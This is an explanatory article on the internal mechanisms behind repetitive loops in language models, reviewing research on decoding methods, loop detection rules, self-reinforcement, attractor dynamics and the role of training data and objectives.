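# Why language models fall into repetitive loops or continue coherently: the internal mechanisms

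## How a model generates text and what counts as a loop

A large language model is a neural network that takes text as input and computes the probability of every possible next piece of text. A program then picks one piece, appends it and runs the network again on the longer text, repeating these steps to generate the whole output. Usually the output follows sensibly from what came before. Sometimes, though, the model falls into what researchers call a loop, writing the same phrase, list entry or step of reasoning again and again, often until it reaches the maximum length its operator allows.

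Language models have fallen into loops since at least 2019, when Holtzman, Buys and colleagues published *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. It shows a continuation of a news story about unicorns that soon consists of little but the name of a Mexican university. Newer models still loop. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026), Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues asked Google's open Gemma 4 models to list the 88 constellations, and the smallest model looped in 7 out of 8 runs.

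### One token at a time

The pieces are tokens: words, parts of words, punctuation marks, line breaks. A model has a fixed vocabulary of them, and it treats the probability of a whole text as a product, with each token conditional on everything to its left:

P(x₁ … xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

The network outputs a raw score, called a logit, for each vocabulary entry. To get probabilities, the program exponentiates every logit and divides each result by the sum of the results. Generation stops when the model produces an end marker or reaches its token limit.

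The rule for picking a token from these probabilities is the decoding method. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same text each time (small numerical differences aside). The alternative is to draw at random, in proportion to the probabilities, and to control how adventurous the draw is. Temperature does this by dividing every logit by a number τ before the exponentiation:

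p(i) = exp(u(i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(u(j)/τ)

Suppose three candidates have logits 2, 1 and 0. At τ = 1 their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At τ = 0.5 the leader rises to 87% and the last candidate falls below 2%, and as τ approaches zero the draw turns into greedy decoding. Top-p sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced under the name nucleus sampling, instead cuts off the unlikely tail. It keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p and rescales those. With p = 0.9 and τ = 1, the example keeps the first two candidates, now at 73% and 27%, and drops the third. (Top-k sampling is cruder: it keeps a fixed number of candidates, whatever their probabilities.)

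How often a model loops depends heavily on the decoding method. Holtzman and colleagues generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model, and counted those that ended in a phrase repeated at least three times. This happened in 73.66% of passages with greedy decoding and 0.36% with top-p sampling at 0.95, compared with 0.28% of human text.

The Gemma 4 loops appeared under ordinary random sampling at temperature 0.7, so greedy decoding is not the only cause of loops, and randomness does not always prevent them. Greedy decoding explains only why a loop continues while the repeated token is the most probable, not how that token became the most probable or why it stays so. Each pass through the loop adds another copy of the phrase to the input, so the network never receives the same input twice. For the loop to persist, the network has to keep ranking the same tokens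 first as its input changes, and the decoding method alone cannot explain why it does.

### Inside the network, and how to test its parts

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. At each token position, the network keeps a running vector called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to it. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector into logits. Because the layers' outputs are added together, one can estimate how much each part of the network raised or lowered a given token's logit.

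Attention heads, one of the two kinds of parts in a layer, move information from earlier token positions to the current one. *Repetitions are not all alike* (Mahaut and Franzon, 2025) defines a head's update as A = a(norm(x)), where x is the stream from the layer below. The layer adds this update to the stream. No other part of a standard transformer carries information between positions, so any copying of earlier text must go through attention. The best-known copying component, the induction head, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the token that followed it more likely to come next.

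The other part is the feed-forward network, also called the MLP, which works on each position separately. Each of its neurons computes a single number from the stream, called its activation, and adds a fixed direction to the stream in proportion to that number. Gemma-2B, a small model examined in *Repetition Neurons* (Hiraoka and Inui, 2024), has 294,912 neurons in 18 layers. Some models replace part of the feed-forward network with many parallel "experts" and use a router to select a few of them for each token. Because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, some researchers instead work with directions that a sparse autoencoder has learned from the activations.

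The most direct way to test whether a component matters is ablation, which means switching it off and seeing what changes. Hiraoka and Inui set the activations of chosen neurons to 0 from the token where a text had begun to repeat, then counted how many texts still looped. Lazaridis and colleagues switched off the attention output or the MLP output of each layer, one layer at a time, and measured the change in the probability of the next token in the loop. A drop means that the layer was supporting the loop, at least for that token. Because any damage can alter a text, the result needs to be compared with a matched random control, in which researchers apply the same intervention to the same number of randomly chosen components.

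Ablating hundreds of thousands of neurons one by one would take as many runs. Attribution estimates all the effects at once. Lazaridis and colleagues gave each neuron the score

Δ = − Σ a(p) · ∂ log P(loop token) / ∂a(p),

where a(p) is the neuron's activation at position p and the sum runs over positions. The derivative measures how the log-probability of the loop token responds to a small change in the activation, and multiplying by the activation extends that estimate all the way down to zero. A positive score means that removing the neuron should make the loop token more likely, so the neuron works against the loop; a negative score marks a neuron that supports it. The whole thing is a straight-line extrapolation from a small change to a large one, which can go wrong. Lazaridis and colleagues therefore used the scores only to draw up a list of candidates and tested those by actually editing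 the model.

In steering, the researcher adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model generates and checks whether the behaviour appears. Hiraoka and Inui did something similar when they added 1.0 to the activations of selected neurons in texts that had not been looping. Steering can show that changing the activations is enough to produce a behaviour, while ablation can show that the behaviour depends on a part of the model, and neither result implies the other.

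### A definition, and the rules that stand in for it

Mahaut and Franzon give a clean definition of a loop. Write w(t) for the token at position t. The text is in a loop if there is a position T and a number n such that

w(t) = w(t+n) for all t ≥ T.

The text can be anything before token T, after which it repeats every n tokens, starting with token T itself. The smallest such n is the cycle length, and one pass through the repeated sequence is a cycle. If each word is one token and "the cat sat the dog ran the dog ran the dog ran" continues this way forever, T is 4 and n is 3.

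No finite output can meet the "for all t" condition, since a model that has written a sentence fifty times might not write it a fifty-first time. Experimenters therefore use rules that a program can check, and they have chosen rather different ones.

Hiraoka and Inui wanted texts in which repetition has a clear starting point. They counted a text as repetitive if the same run of ten tokens (a 10-gram) appears three times at equal intervals within 100 tokens, and they dated the onset to its second appearance. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, studied models that write up to 30,000 tokens of working before they answer. Such working has good reason to reuse a lot of wording. Their rule is much stricter and requires some 30-gram to appear at least 20 times anywhere in the response. Lazaridis and colleagues have two rules. One requires an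 exact period of 5 to 40 tokens, repeated at least three times at the end of the output. The other requires four consecutive lines with the same content, ignoring list numbers, spacing and capitalization.

Take an invented harbour notice:

> The ferry leaves at noon from the north pier.
> The ferry leaves at noon from the north pier.
> The ferry leaves at noon from the north pier.
> Tickets cost four euros.

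If every word, full stop and line break counts as one token, the ferry sentence has eleven tokens. The notice is a loop only under the 10-gram rule. Without the line about tickets, the text would end with the repetition and would also be a loop under the rule about token periods. If the notice were instead a numbered list of departures, from "1. Noon" to "4. Noon", the changing numbers would break every exact match, and the text would be a loop only under the rule about lines. The 30-gram rule applies only once the model has written the ferry sentence 22 times.

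| Rule | Notice as printed | Without the ticket line | "1. Noon" to "4. Noon" | 22 copies at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal definition, as far as the text goes | no | yes | no | yes |
| 10-gram, three times at equal intervals (Hiraoka and Inui) | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 30-gram, 20 times (Pipis and colleagues) | no | no | no | yes |
| 5–40 token period at the end (Lazaridis and colleagues) | no | yes | no | yes |
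| Four lines with the same content (Lazaridis and colleagues) | no | no | yes | yes |

The rule used to detect loops can change a finding on real outputs. Pipis and colleagues ran their models with greedy decoding on problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. The model QwQ-32B looped in 4% of responses under their own, stricter rule and in 49% under a looser one, which counted a 10-gram appearing ten times as a loop. They read the additional responses and found that nearly all were false alarms, such as a solution that kept reusing one algebraic expression. The ranking of models also depended on the rule. DeepSeek's distilled Qwen-32B looped more than OpenThinker3-7B under the stricter rule (37% against 10%) but less under the looser one (64% against 72%).

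The rules also cannot simply be ranked from lenient to strict. Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*, a July 2026 company blog post about its own training method, counts a section as a loop if it repeats at least four times over at least 60 characters. Lazaridis and colleagues compared that detector with theirs on 81 outputs, 44 of which human reviewers judged to be repetitive. Their detector found 36 of the 44 and raised five false alarms. Liquid AI's found 26 and raised one false alarm, and most of the outputs it missed were lists with a repeated entry. But on 400 responses from a different model, Qwen3.5-4B, Liquid AI's detector flagged 181 and the Lazaridis detector flagged 74. Loop rates from different papers are therefore comparable only if the rule, the model and the kind of prompt all match.

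### Tight, soft and doom loops

Part of the disagreement arises because models get stuck in different ways. In a tight loop, the model repeats a short phrase word for word until it reaches its output limit. The largest Gemma 4 model did this when asked for the episodes of *The Wire*, repeatedly writing a fragment about an episode called "The Detail" followed by "no".

In a soft loop, the model continues a list but gives the same answer for every new entry. The smallest Gemma 4 model, for example, listed 47 constellations, mostly correctly, then gave "Volans" for every number from 48 to 88. Because the numbers kept increasing, this output does not meet the formal definition of a loop.

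A doom loop is endless self-correction over the same uncertain point, often without exact repetition. The largest model could generate thousands of tokens about the title of one *Wire* episode, proposing it, rejecting it, writing that it was looping and starting over. Liquid AI and *Jais 3* (2026), the report on a family of Arabic-centred models, use "doom loop" for any span that repeats until the token budget runs out, which Lazaridis and colleagues call a tight loop. Lazaridis and colleagues' narrower definition of a doom loop is more useful because it describes a failure that exact-match detectors tend to miss.

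One kind of loop can turn into another within a single response. Pipis and colleagues show a small model working on a puzzle about pairs of letters. For a while, the model repeatedly derives, in varying words, that each pair is in alphabetical order. Later it repeats that statement almost word for word and never leaves the loop.

### Repetition without a fault, and faults without repetition

Plenty of good text repeats itself. Songs have refrains, tables have columns full of the same entry, and a program may call one function on dozens of lines. A crude remedy for loops shows what happens when a decoder ignores this. A repetition penalty lowers the score of every token that has already appeared. Lazaridis and colleagues set it to 1.30 on one of the smaller Gemma 4 models and requested a long program in the language Rust. In 22 of 30 runs the model wrote on until the token limit, and at least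 20 of those programs were corrupt. The command `writeln!`, which such a program needs many times, had given way to `writable!`, which does not exist. Without the penalty all 30 runs were sound, and so they were at a milder setting of 1.15. (The largest model coped with all three settings.)

Detectors can also mistake legitimate repetition for a loop. Before finishing its list of constellations, the largest model sometimes checked the alphabet in its working and wrote "(none)" for W, X, Y and Z. Because those four lines had the same content, the detector reported soft loops in eight responses that were complete and had ended normally. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) separates loops of statements from loops of numbers, because a calculation may require repeated digits, and applies its early-warning method only to statements. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) counts a repetitive response as a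 persistent loop only if it also fails to finish before the length limit, so a deliberate restatement or a repeated equation followed by a normal ending does not qualify.

Text without a loop can still be bad. When Holtzman and colleagues sampled from GPT-2's full distribution with no cut-off, only 0.22% of the passages ended in repetition, slightly less than for human text, but many were gibberish. A list without a loop can also be false, stop halfway or fail to stop. Lazaridis and colleagues gave the unedited 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens for three difficult lists. Of 48 runs, 14 finished and 17 ended in a tight loop. In the other 17, the model kept correcting itself until it reached the limit, and the detector found no loop.

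## What output probabilities show as a loop forms

Researchers can learn a good deal about a loop by recording the probability of each token as the text grows, without examining the network's internals.

### Why the most probable text was repetitive

Holtzman and colleagues used these probabilities to test the idea behind greedy decoding, that a good model gives its highest probabilities to good text. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A text has a perplexity of 12 if its tokens are, on average, as hard to predict as a draw from 12 equally likely candidates.

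Under GPT-2 Large, human-written passages had a perplexity of 12.38, or a typical probability of about 8% per token. The model's own greedy output had a perplexity of 1.50, or about 67% per token. Beam search, which extends several candidate texts in parallel and keeps the most probable ones, produced text with a perplexity of 1.48. Of the beam search passages, 28.94% ended in repetition.

Holtzman and colleagues found that human text was much less probable per token than the text beam search produced, so they rejected the explanation that the search had missed good text with an even higher probability. A more thorough search would probably move further away from human writing. They conjectured that people avoid stating the obvious and so keep choosing words a reader could not have guessed, which a decoder that always favors likely words leaves out.

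These averages don't show whether the repetition or the high probability came first. A passage that loops for most of its length has low perplexity because it loops, whatever the probabilities were before the loop began. In a more informative test, Holtzman and colleagues repeated a phrase in the input and measured its probability, which rose with each repetition for the vast majority of phrases they tried, including randomly sampled ones. Because they supplied the repetition themselves, it came before the rise in probability.

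### Each copy makes the next one more likely

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, turned this observation into a controlled experiment. They trained a transformer with 750 million parameters on Wikitext-103, a collection of over 100 million words in which only 0.02% of sentences repeat the one before. They then took a sentence, copied it 100 times, fed the result to the model and recorded the average token probability in each copy:

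TP(n) = (1/L) · Σₗ P(l-th token of copy n | everything before it),

where L is the length of the sentence. They also counted how many tokens had become more probable than in the first occurrence, and how many of those greedy decoding would now pick. Copying by hand let them test sentences that the model would never have written itself. They used 1,000 sentences each from Wikitext-103 and a corpus of books, plus 1,000 strings of random tokens.

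A single earlier copy made more than 90% of the tokens more probable. For example, "oranges" is more likely after "I love oranges. I love" than after "I love" alone. All three measures kept rising with further copies, almost without a dip, until they levelled off. Xu and colleagues call this self-reinforcement.

The effect was stronger for sentences that were probable to begin with. When Xu and colleagues sorted the Wikitext sentences into five groups by initial probability, the groups that started higher also ended higher. Greedy decoding selects probable sentences, so it fills the context with those most prone to repetition. Sampling helps because it produces less probable sentences and can also choose a different token partway through a copy.

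If self-reinforcement sustains loops, training a model against it should reduce them. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned their model on artificially repeated sentences, pushing the probability of each token toward half its value in the previous copy. Under greedy decoding, the share of duplicate sentences fell from 14.50% to 2.85%. An older method, unlikelihood training, lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared, and its stronger version cut duplicate sentences to 0.05%. Yet when Xu and colleagues fed repeated sentences to models trained with unlikelihood, the token probabilities still rose from copy to copy. So a model can apparently avoid loops by rarely starting one, even if it would still get stuck in a loop already present in its input.

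### The same effect in useful text

A model can often learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, argue that this in-context learning relies on the same reinforcement as loops do. They tested OPT and LLaMA models with up to 65 billion parameters. Repeating "Answer is A" raised the probability of "A" from 0.03 to almost 1 in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA.

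Even random strings approached a probability of 1 in these models, whereas Xu and colleagues had found a weaker effect for random strings. Yan and colleagues suggest that the size of the models and their training data explains the difference. If so, a low initial probability does much less to prevent loops in a large model.

They also looked for the smallest pattern that reinforces itself. In each copy of a sentence, they kept the same two tokens and replaced the rest with new random ones. After several copies, the first token raised the probability of the second from about 0 to 0.4 when the two were adjacent, and to about 0.2 when other tokens separated them, regardless of how many. A pattern can therefore reinforce itself without exact repetition, which may help explain soft loops, where the list numbers keep changing.

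In a prompt with worked examples, the repeated link between "Answer:" and a letter keeps the model to the permitted answers, but it can also bias it toward one letter. Yan and colleagues gave LLaMA-65B five multiple-choice examples and shuffled the options so that the right answer was always D. On new questions, accuracy rose from 52% to 77% where D was correct and fell from 63% to 58% where it was not. Removing all such reinforcement to prevent loops would probably damage its useful effects too.

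### Why early loops are easy to leave

If a cycle has ten tokens and each has the same probability q given everything before it, sampling from the full distribution completes another cycle with probability q¹⁰.

| Probability per token | One more cycle | Ten more cycles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6% | practically 0 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% |

When each token that continues the loop has a probability of 0.6, sampling leaves the loop more than 99 times out of 100. Greedy decoding never leaves it, because a token with a probability of 0.6 is always the most probable one. At 0.99, the two methods behave much more alike. In real loops, self-reinforcement raises the probabilities toward those in the lower rows of this table.

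Top-p sampling can make it impossible to leave a loop. With a threshold of 0.95, a token with a probability of 0.99 exceeds the threshold by itself, so the sampler discards every alternative and the 90% in the table becomes 100%. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) calls a position locked when the sampler is certain to emit the loop token.

A loop might go on forever even without a lock. If the chance of leaving stayed at 10% per cycle, the loop would be sure to end at some point. But suppose it shrank as 1/n² from the second cycle on, so that it was 1/4, then 1/9, then 1/16. The chance of never leaving would be

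(1 − 1/4) · (1 − 1/9) · (1 − 1/16) · … = 1/2,

and half of all such loops would never end, although no token ever became certain. For this reason *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* treats "no permanent lock" and "the loop ends with probability 1" as separate claims.

### Uncertainty before the loop, confidence inside it

In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) propose that models fall back on repetition when their knowledge runs out. They wrote 95 list questions with at most 15 correct answers each, such as the colours of the Olympic rings, but asked for 25 answers. They labelled each answer as correct, invented or repeated. Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, almost always gave correct answers first, then invented ones, then repetitions. For every combination of model and dataset, the order of answers differed from a random order (p < 10⁻⁸).

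The labelling guarantees part of that order. An item counts as a repetition only if it has already appeared, so no list can start with one, whereas a random ordering of the labels can. The labelling doesn't force correct answers to come before invented ones, so that part of the finding is better supported.

In a version of the test that did not ask for a fixed number of answers, the larger Pythia models repeated fewer items than the smaller ones (9.7 against 16.4) and invented more (6.2 against 2.9). Raising the temperature of Pythia-12B also reduced repetition and increased invention, and the model gave fewer correct answers. A model that loops less may therefore just be making more false statements, which are harder to spot.

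Inside a loop, nearly all the probability is on one token. Mahaut and Franzon describe this as a paradox, because if uncertainty triggers loops, one might expect the probability to be spread over many tokens. The paradox may disappear if loops form in two stages, with the model uncertain in the first and becoming confident in the second. At entry, no continuation stands out, and the model picks a phrase from the context, perhaps by a narrow margin. During lock-in, each copy of the phrase raises the probability of the next.

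The evidence for lock-in is strong. The experiments with copied sentences show it directly, and *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) found the same rapid rise toward certainty with a sentence about a cemetery. In text that models wrote themselves, Pipis and colleagues saw a fairly normal distribution at the start of a loop and confidence that grew as the loop continued, which the two-stage account predicts. They also produced repetition without lock-in, using a toy navigation task in which a model could take an action that returned it to the start. The probability of that action stayed roughly constant as the model kept returning, but it climbed toward 1 if 0.1% of the training examples were endless loops.

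How a loop starts is much less clear. *Circular Reasoning* found that words such as "But" and "Wait", and the model's attention to them, peak just before repetition begins. These words tend to appear where the model's distribution is spread out, which is consistent with uncertainty triggering loops, but the finding shows only that the two coincide. Other evidence points the opposite way. Xu and colleagues found the strongest reinforcement for sentences that were probable from the outset, and in the spontaneous loops Mahaut and Franzon studied, the probabilities were already high in the first cycle. Loops may therefore also start from bland sentences that the model rates as highly probable.

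The findings seem to conflict partly because "uncertainty" has two meanings here. Ivgi and colleagues mean missing knowledge, which they create through their choice of questions, while the other studies measure how widely the model spreads its probability over tokens. A model may be unable to name another constellation and still give a high probability to repeating the last one. Ivgi and colleagues suggest that a fallback, once selected, could raise certain logits and hide the uncertainty that led to it. This may well be true, but it makes their hypothesis hard to refute from outputs alone, because a spread-out distribution would support it and a concentrated one would still be consistent with it. The two-stage account resolves the apparent contradiction but doesn't establish that missing knowledge is the usual trigger.

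### The loop as an attractor

Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2025), in *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models*, describe the process in the language of dynamical systems. At each step t, the log-probabilities of all the tokens in the vocabulary form a single point x(t) in a space with one axis per token. A text therefore traces a path, and one can ask how often the path comes back close to where it has been:

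S(ε) = share of pairs (i, j) for which ‖x(i) − x(j)‖ < ε.

The correlation dimension is the exponent d when S(ε) shrinks in proportion to ε^d as ε gets small. For points scattered along a line, halving ε halves the number of close pairs, so d is 1. For points scattered over a flat surface, halving ε leaves a quarter of the close pairs, so d is 2. A path that cycles exactly through the same ten points has a dimension of 0, because many of its pairs coincide and so stay within ε however small it becomes.

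Articles from an encyclopedia of philosophy had an average dimension of 6.27, and explicitly repetitive texts had 1.83. Du and Tanaka-Ishii also report values below 2 for the Pólya urn, a textbook case of self-reinforcement in which one draws a ball and returns it with another of the same colour.

They interpret degeneration as a sudden collapse of the path onto a lower-dimensional attractor, a set of states that a system approaches and then stays in. They write that such collapses are generally irreversible. This matches lock-in quite well, but their measurements support the interpretation only in part. Incoherent text has a low dimension too, not just loops. In a set of responses written by GPT-4o, the average dimension was 5.04 for normal text, 3.80 for repetitive text and 3.96 for incoherent text. And since the dimension summarizes a whole stretch of text, it cannot by itself show that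 a collapse was irreversible. Xu and colleagues mention earlier work in which models that received repetitive text as a prompt recovered under random sampling, so the collapse can hardly be irreversible under every decoding method.

Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, distinguishes reaching such a state from staying in it. He started each model from 96 random token pairs, let it see only the last two tokens, and always took the most probable next token. With GPT-Neo 1.3B, 54% of the runs reached the line break, but none stayed there. With Pythia-410M, 45% reached it and nearly all of those stayed. These results concern very short fragments, and in four of six models, such self-continuing endpoints had vanished once the window reached 16 tokens.

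### What the output cannot reveal

Xu and colleagues leave open why the probabilities rise, and say that the answer may lie in the network's architecture, its embeddings (the vectors that stand for tokens) or language itself. Output probabilities cannot decide the matter, because they reflect only the sum of what all the components contribute. The ratio between the probability of the loop token and that of its strongest rival depends on a single difference:

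p(loop) / p(rival) = exp(u(loop) − u(rival)).

Suppose this difference in logits grows from 1 to 4 over several cycles, which raises the odds from about 3 to 1 to about 55 to 1. A copying head might have added 3 to the loop token's logit, or a component that had been lowering that logit by 3 might have stopped doing so. The recorded probabilities would be identical in both cases, but switching off the copying head could break the loop in the first case, while the remedy in the second would be to restore the component that had lowered the logit.

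## What theory, training experiments and model comparisons show about where loops come from

There are two main explanations of where loops come from. The first is that models learn to repeat from their training data, because people repeat words and phrases in ordinary writing, though models do it far more. The second is that loops come from copying mechanisms that the network develops during training. These explanations overlap, because a network can learn to copy only from data, but they lead to different expectations. If the data alone determine looping, changing the training text should change how often a model loops, and models trained on the same text should behave alike.

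### A random walk that keeps coming back

In *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020) expressed the data explanation mathematically. They began with a drastically simplified model that chooses each word based only on the word before it. Such a model is a Markov chain, described by a single table B, in which B(i, j) is the probability that word j follows word i.

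Suppose "again" follows "and" with probability 0.5, and "and" follows "again" with probability 0.4. A text that has reached "and" has a 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 chance of going straight round to "and" again, and a 0.2² = 0.04 chance of doing so twice in a row. Fu and colleagues add up such chances for every word and every length of circuit:

R = Σₖ tr(B²ᵏ) / (ζn)ᵏ

Here n is the size of the vocabulary, and ζn is the average number of words that can follow a given word. The trace, tr, adds up, over all words, the chance that a walk starting at that word is back there after 2k steps, which is long enough for two rounds of a k-step circuit. The division adjusts for the number of paths the walk could have taken.

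They then prove that R stays below a ceiling, and that the ceiling rises when some word has a high inflow:

inflow(j) = Σᵢ B(i, j)

A word's inflow is the sum, over the whole vocabulary, of the probabilities with which other words lead to it. (The ceiling uses the two-step version, with B² in place of B.) If many words lead to "the", a text that has just used "the" will soon use it again. Inflow differs from frequency because it counts every preceding word equally, however rare. "Involved" is not a very common word, so the phrase "involved in" adds little to the frequency of "in", but it adds a lot to its inflow. Since human language has many words with high inflow, Fu and colleagues conclude that language itself causes the repetition.

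Their remedy was to merge high-inflow pairs such as "involved in" into single tokens before training. They trained a language model on Wikipedia articles and measured the share of words that had already occurred shortly before. That share was 59.0% with greedy decoding, 23.4% with top-p sampling and 18.0% with merged pairs and sampling. Human readers noticed much less difference, rating greedy output 3.34, top-p output 3.38 and merged-pair output 3.40 on a scale where 5 means no repetition.

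The argument explains how a text returns to a phrase better than how it gets stuck there. In a Markov chain, the table of next-word probabilities never changes, so another cycle is as likely after fifty cycles as after one. Xu and colleagues found that in real models, another cycle becomes more likely with each copy. Fu and colleagues extend their result to models with a longer memory, but they assume that each step's table differs from the fixed table B only by small, independent errors that average out to zero. Self-reinforcement breaks that assumption because its changes all go in the same direction. The extension also requires more than four possible next words on average, so it doesn't cover greedy decoding, which allows only one and produces the most loops.

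*Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025) still uses a Markov analysis, although the mechanisms it lists, copying from recent history and self-reinforcement, depend on more context than a single word.

Inflow has also done badly in a direct test. Vera Zúñiga looked at the tokens where his greedy two-token runs most often ended, and for 13 models he could compare them with a text corpus. In 12 of the 13, the token was in the top tenth of the vocabulary by inflow, as the theory predicts, but common words tend to have high inflow. When he compared each token with the 50 tokens closest to it in frequency, its inflow was unusually high in only one model, and the median token ranked at the 32nd percentile, against the 50th expected by chance. For three models whose usual endpoint was not English, he repeated the comparison in the right language, and the tokens ranked at the 6th percentile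 for Spanish, the 16th for Korean and the 96th for Japanese. Apart from the Japanese case, the runs seem to end at common words, and inflow seems to explain nothing further.

### What the training objective rewards

Standard training raises the probability a network gives to the token that comes next in human text. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, blame this objective for much of the repetition. They argue that it optimizes the whole probability distribution, while greedy decoding uses only the most probable token. The model also trains only on human text, so it gets no practice in recovering from its own mistakes.

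The model was biased toward repetition even when people had written all of the preceding text. Its most probable next word was one of the previous 128 words in 62% of cases, compared with 49% for the words people had written. This comparison slightly overstates the bias, because even a perfect model would rank common words first more often than people use them.

Their alternative adds a penalty for words that have already appeared:

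loss = − log P(next word) − α · Σ log(1 − P(c))

The sum runs over every earlier word c in the context except the correct next word, and α sets the strength of the penalty. In a further stage, the model writes its own continuations, and training lowers the probability of any word that belongs to a repeated sequence.

Under greedy decoding, repeated four-word sequences made up 44.2% of the output after ordinary training, 28.3% with the word penalty and 5.8% with both stages, compared with 0.6% in human text. The second stage took only 1,500 updates, and perplexity on human text rose slightly, from 25.6 to 26.7. The second stage also cut repetition in GPT-2 from 50.6% to 4.2%.

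Changing the training objective can prevent most repetition. It is less certain that the ordinary objective causes repetition, because a penalty on repetition would probably reduce it whatever its cause.

### Training on more and less repetitive text

Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, went after the data directly. They measured repetition as the share of two-word sequences that are not new:

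rep-2 = 1 − (number of different word pairs) / (number of word pairs)

"The cat sat the cat ran" has five pairs, four of them different, so its rep-2 is 20%.

One study took five collections of text, including Wikipedia articles, court opinions and medical papers, and sorted the text in each by how repetitive it was, measured by rep-2. It then split each collection into six parts with equal numbers of words and trained a new GPT-2 model on each part. Within each collection, models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive text. The models' repetition rates were more than ten times those of their training text.

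Sorting by repetition probably sorts by other things as well. A repetitive Wikipedia article may be a list of battalions or football results, and the models may have picked up the style of such articles along with the repetition. Li and colleagues therefore ran a better-controlled experiment on complete collections. During training, they found word pairs that occurred more than once in a passage and, with a probability of 60%, hid all occurrences of a pair from the attention heads. The model still had to predict those words but could not look back at the hidden copies. As a control, they hid the same number of randomly chosen words. They hid nothing during generation. The table gives rep-2 under greedy decoding.

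| Training text | Ordinary training | Random words hidden | Repeated words hidden | Human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikitext-103 | 47.05% | 38.33% | 9.78% | 3.56% |
| FreeLaw (court opinions) | 51.74% | 38.82% | 10.15% | 2.77% |
| OpenWebText2 | 73.96% | 63.43% | 25.24% | 4.53% |

Hiding random words helped a little and hiding repeated words helped enormously, so the repeated words clearly matter. But Li and colleagues hid words by limiting what attention could reach during training, and left the repetition in the text. Because the network could not attend to the earlier copies, training did much less to make it good at copying. The result therefore supports the network and data explanations about equally well. Most likely the two describe successive stages of one process, in which repetitive text teaches a network to copy and the copying then produces loops.

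The network also became worse at predicting human text. Its perplexity on Wikitext-103 rose from 21.98 to 28.26, compared with 23.50 when random words were hidden. Li and colleagues examined 300 repeated word pairs to see where copying helps. About half were grammatical, such as pairs with an article or a preposition, and hiding the earlier copy of these made no difference to the prediction. About a quarter belonged to the subject of the text, like the species name "H. gammarus" in an article about lobsters, and these became noticeably harder to predict. Copying helps with such names because an article about a lobster is likely to name it again.

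### Do the other explanations reduce to this one?

Li and colleagues also argue that earlier remedies worked because they, too, kept the model from learning repetition. Their case is strongest against the idea that the ordinary training objective is enough to produce heavy repetition. The model trained with hidden repetitions used that objective, but only 2.14% of its four-word sequences were repeats, down from 32.64%. Welleck and colleagues had shown that ordinary text is not enough either if the objective penalizes repetition. Heavy repetition therefore seems to require both ordinary text and the ordinary objective, and calling one of them the root cause is partly a choice of words.

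For inflow, they repeated the merging of word pairs on Wikitext-103. Merging all high-inflow pairs lowered rep-2 from 47.05% to 41.91%. Merging only those that also recurred within a passage, about a quarter as many words, lowered it to 43.62%. Merging the same number at random raised it to 52.41%. Repetition within passages therefore accounts for most of the benefit, but the benefit was small under greedy decoding.

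Li and colleagues ran a similar test on ScaleGrad, a training method that favours words not yet in the context. Applying the method to all the text brought rep-2 down to 12.49%. Applying it only to repeated words, which made up 19% of the text, gave 17.53%, and applying it to a random 19% gave 22.97%. They cite the better result for repeated words as support for their view. But the random selection achieved about 70% of the full improvement, so repeated words are unlikely to be the only reason the method works.

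The claim about self-reinforcement has the least evidence. Li and colleagues argue that self-reinforcement is a by-product of learning from repetitive text, and they show passages in which the model trained with repetitions hidden avoids endless loops. But avoiding loops doesn't show that self-reinforcement is gone, since unlikelihood training had reduced loops without removing it. Feeding the model a sentence copied 100 times, as Xu and colleagues did with theirs, would have been a much better test.

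Most of these experiments used small models, but Li and colleagues also tested larger ones. In Meta's OPT family, repetition fell steeply as models grew to 6.7 billion parameters and then levelled off, and the 66-billion-parameter model still repeated itself a lot. They also fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, whose greedy output had a rep-2 of 47.79%. Training on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers with little repetition, lowered this to 15.08%. Training on Wikipedia sentences in the same format raised it to 54.10%, and training on a mixture of the two gave 41.63%. These results fit the data explanation, although Alpaca differs from Wikipedia in more than its repetition rate. Repetitive training text also doesn't explain every loop. Pipis and colleagues attribute much of the looping in distilled reasoning models to errors in learning from a larger model that rarely loops.

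### Repeated phrases and repeated documents

Training data can also be repetitive because the same document appears many times during training. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) found that this kind of repetition had the opposite effect on copying. They trained models on 100 billion tokens, most of them unique and the rest a small sample repeated many times. A few repeats did little harm, as did thousands of repeats of a tiny sample, and the damage peaked in between. When 0.1% of the data appeared 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters performed nearly as badly as one less than half its size.

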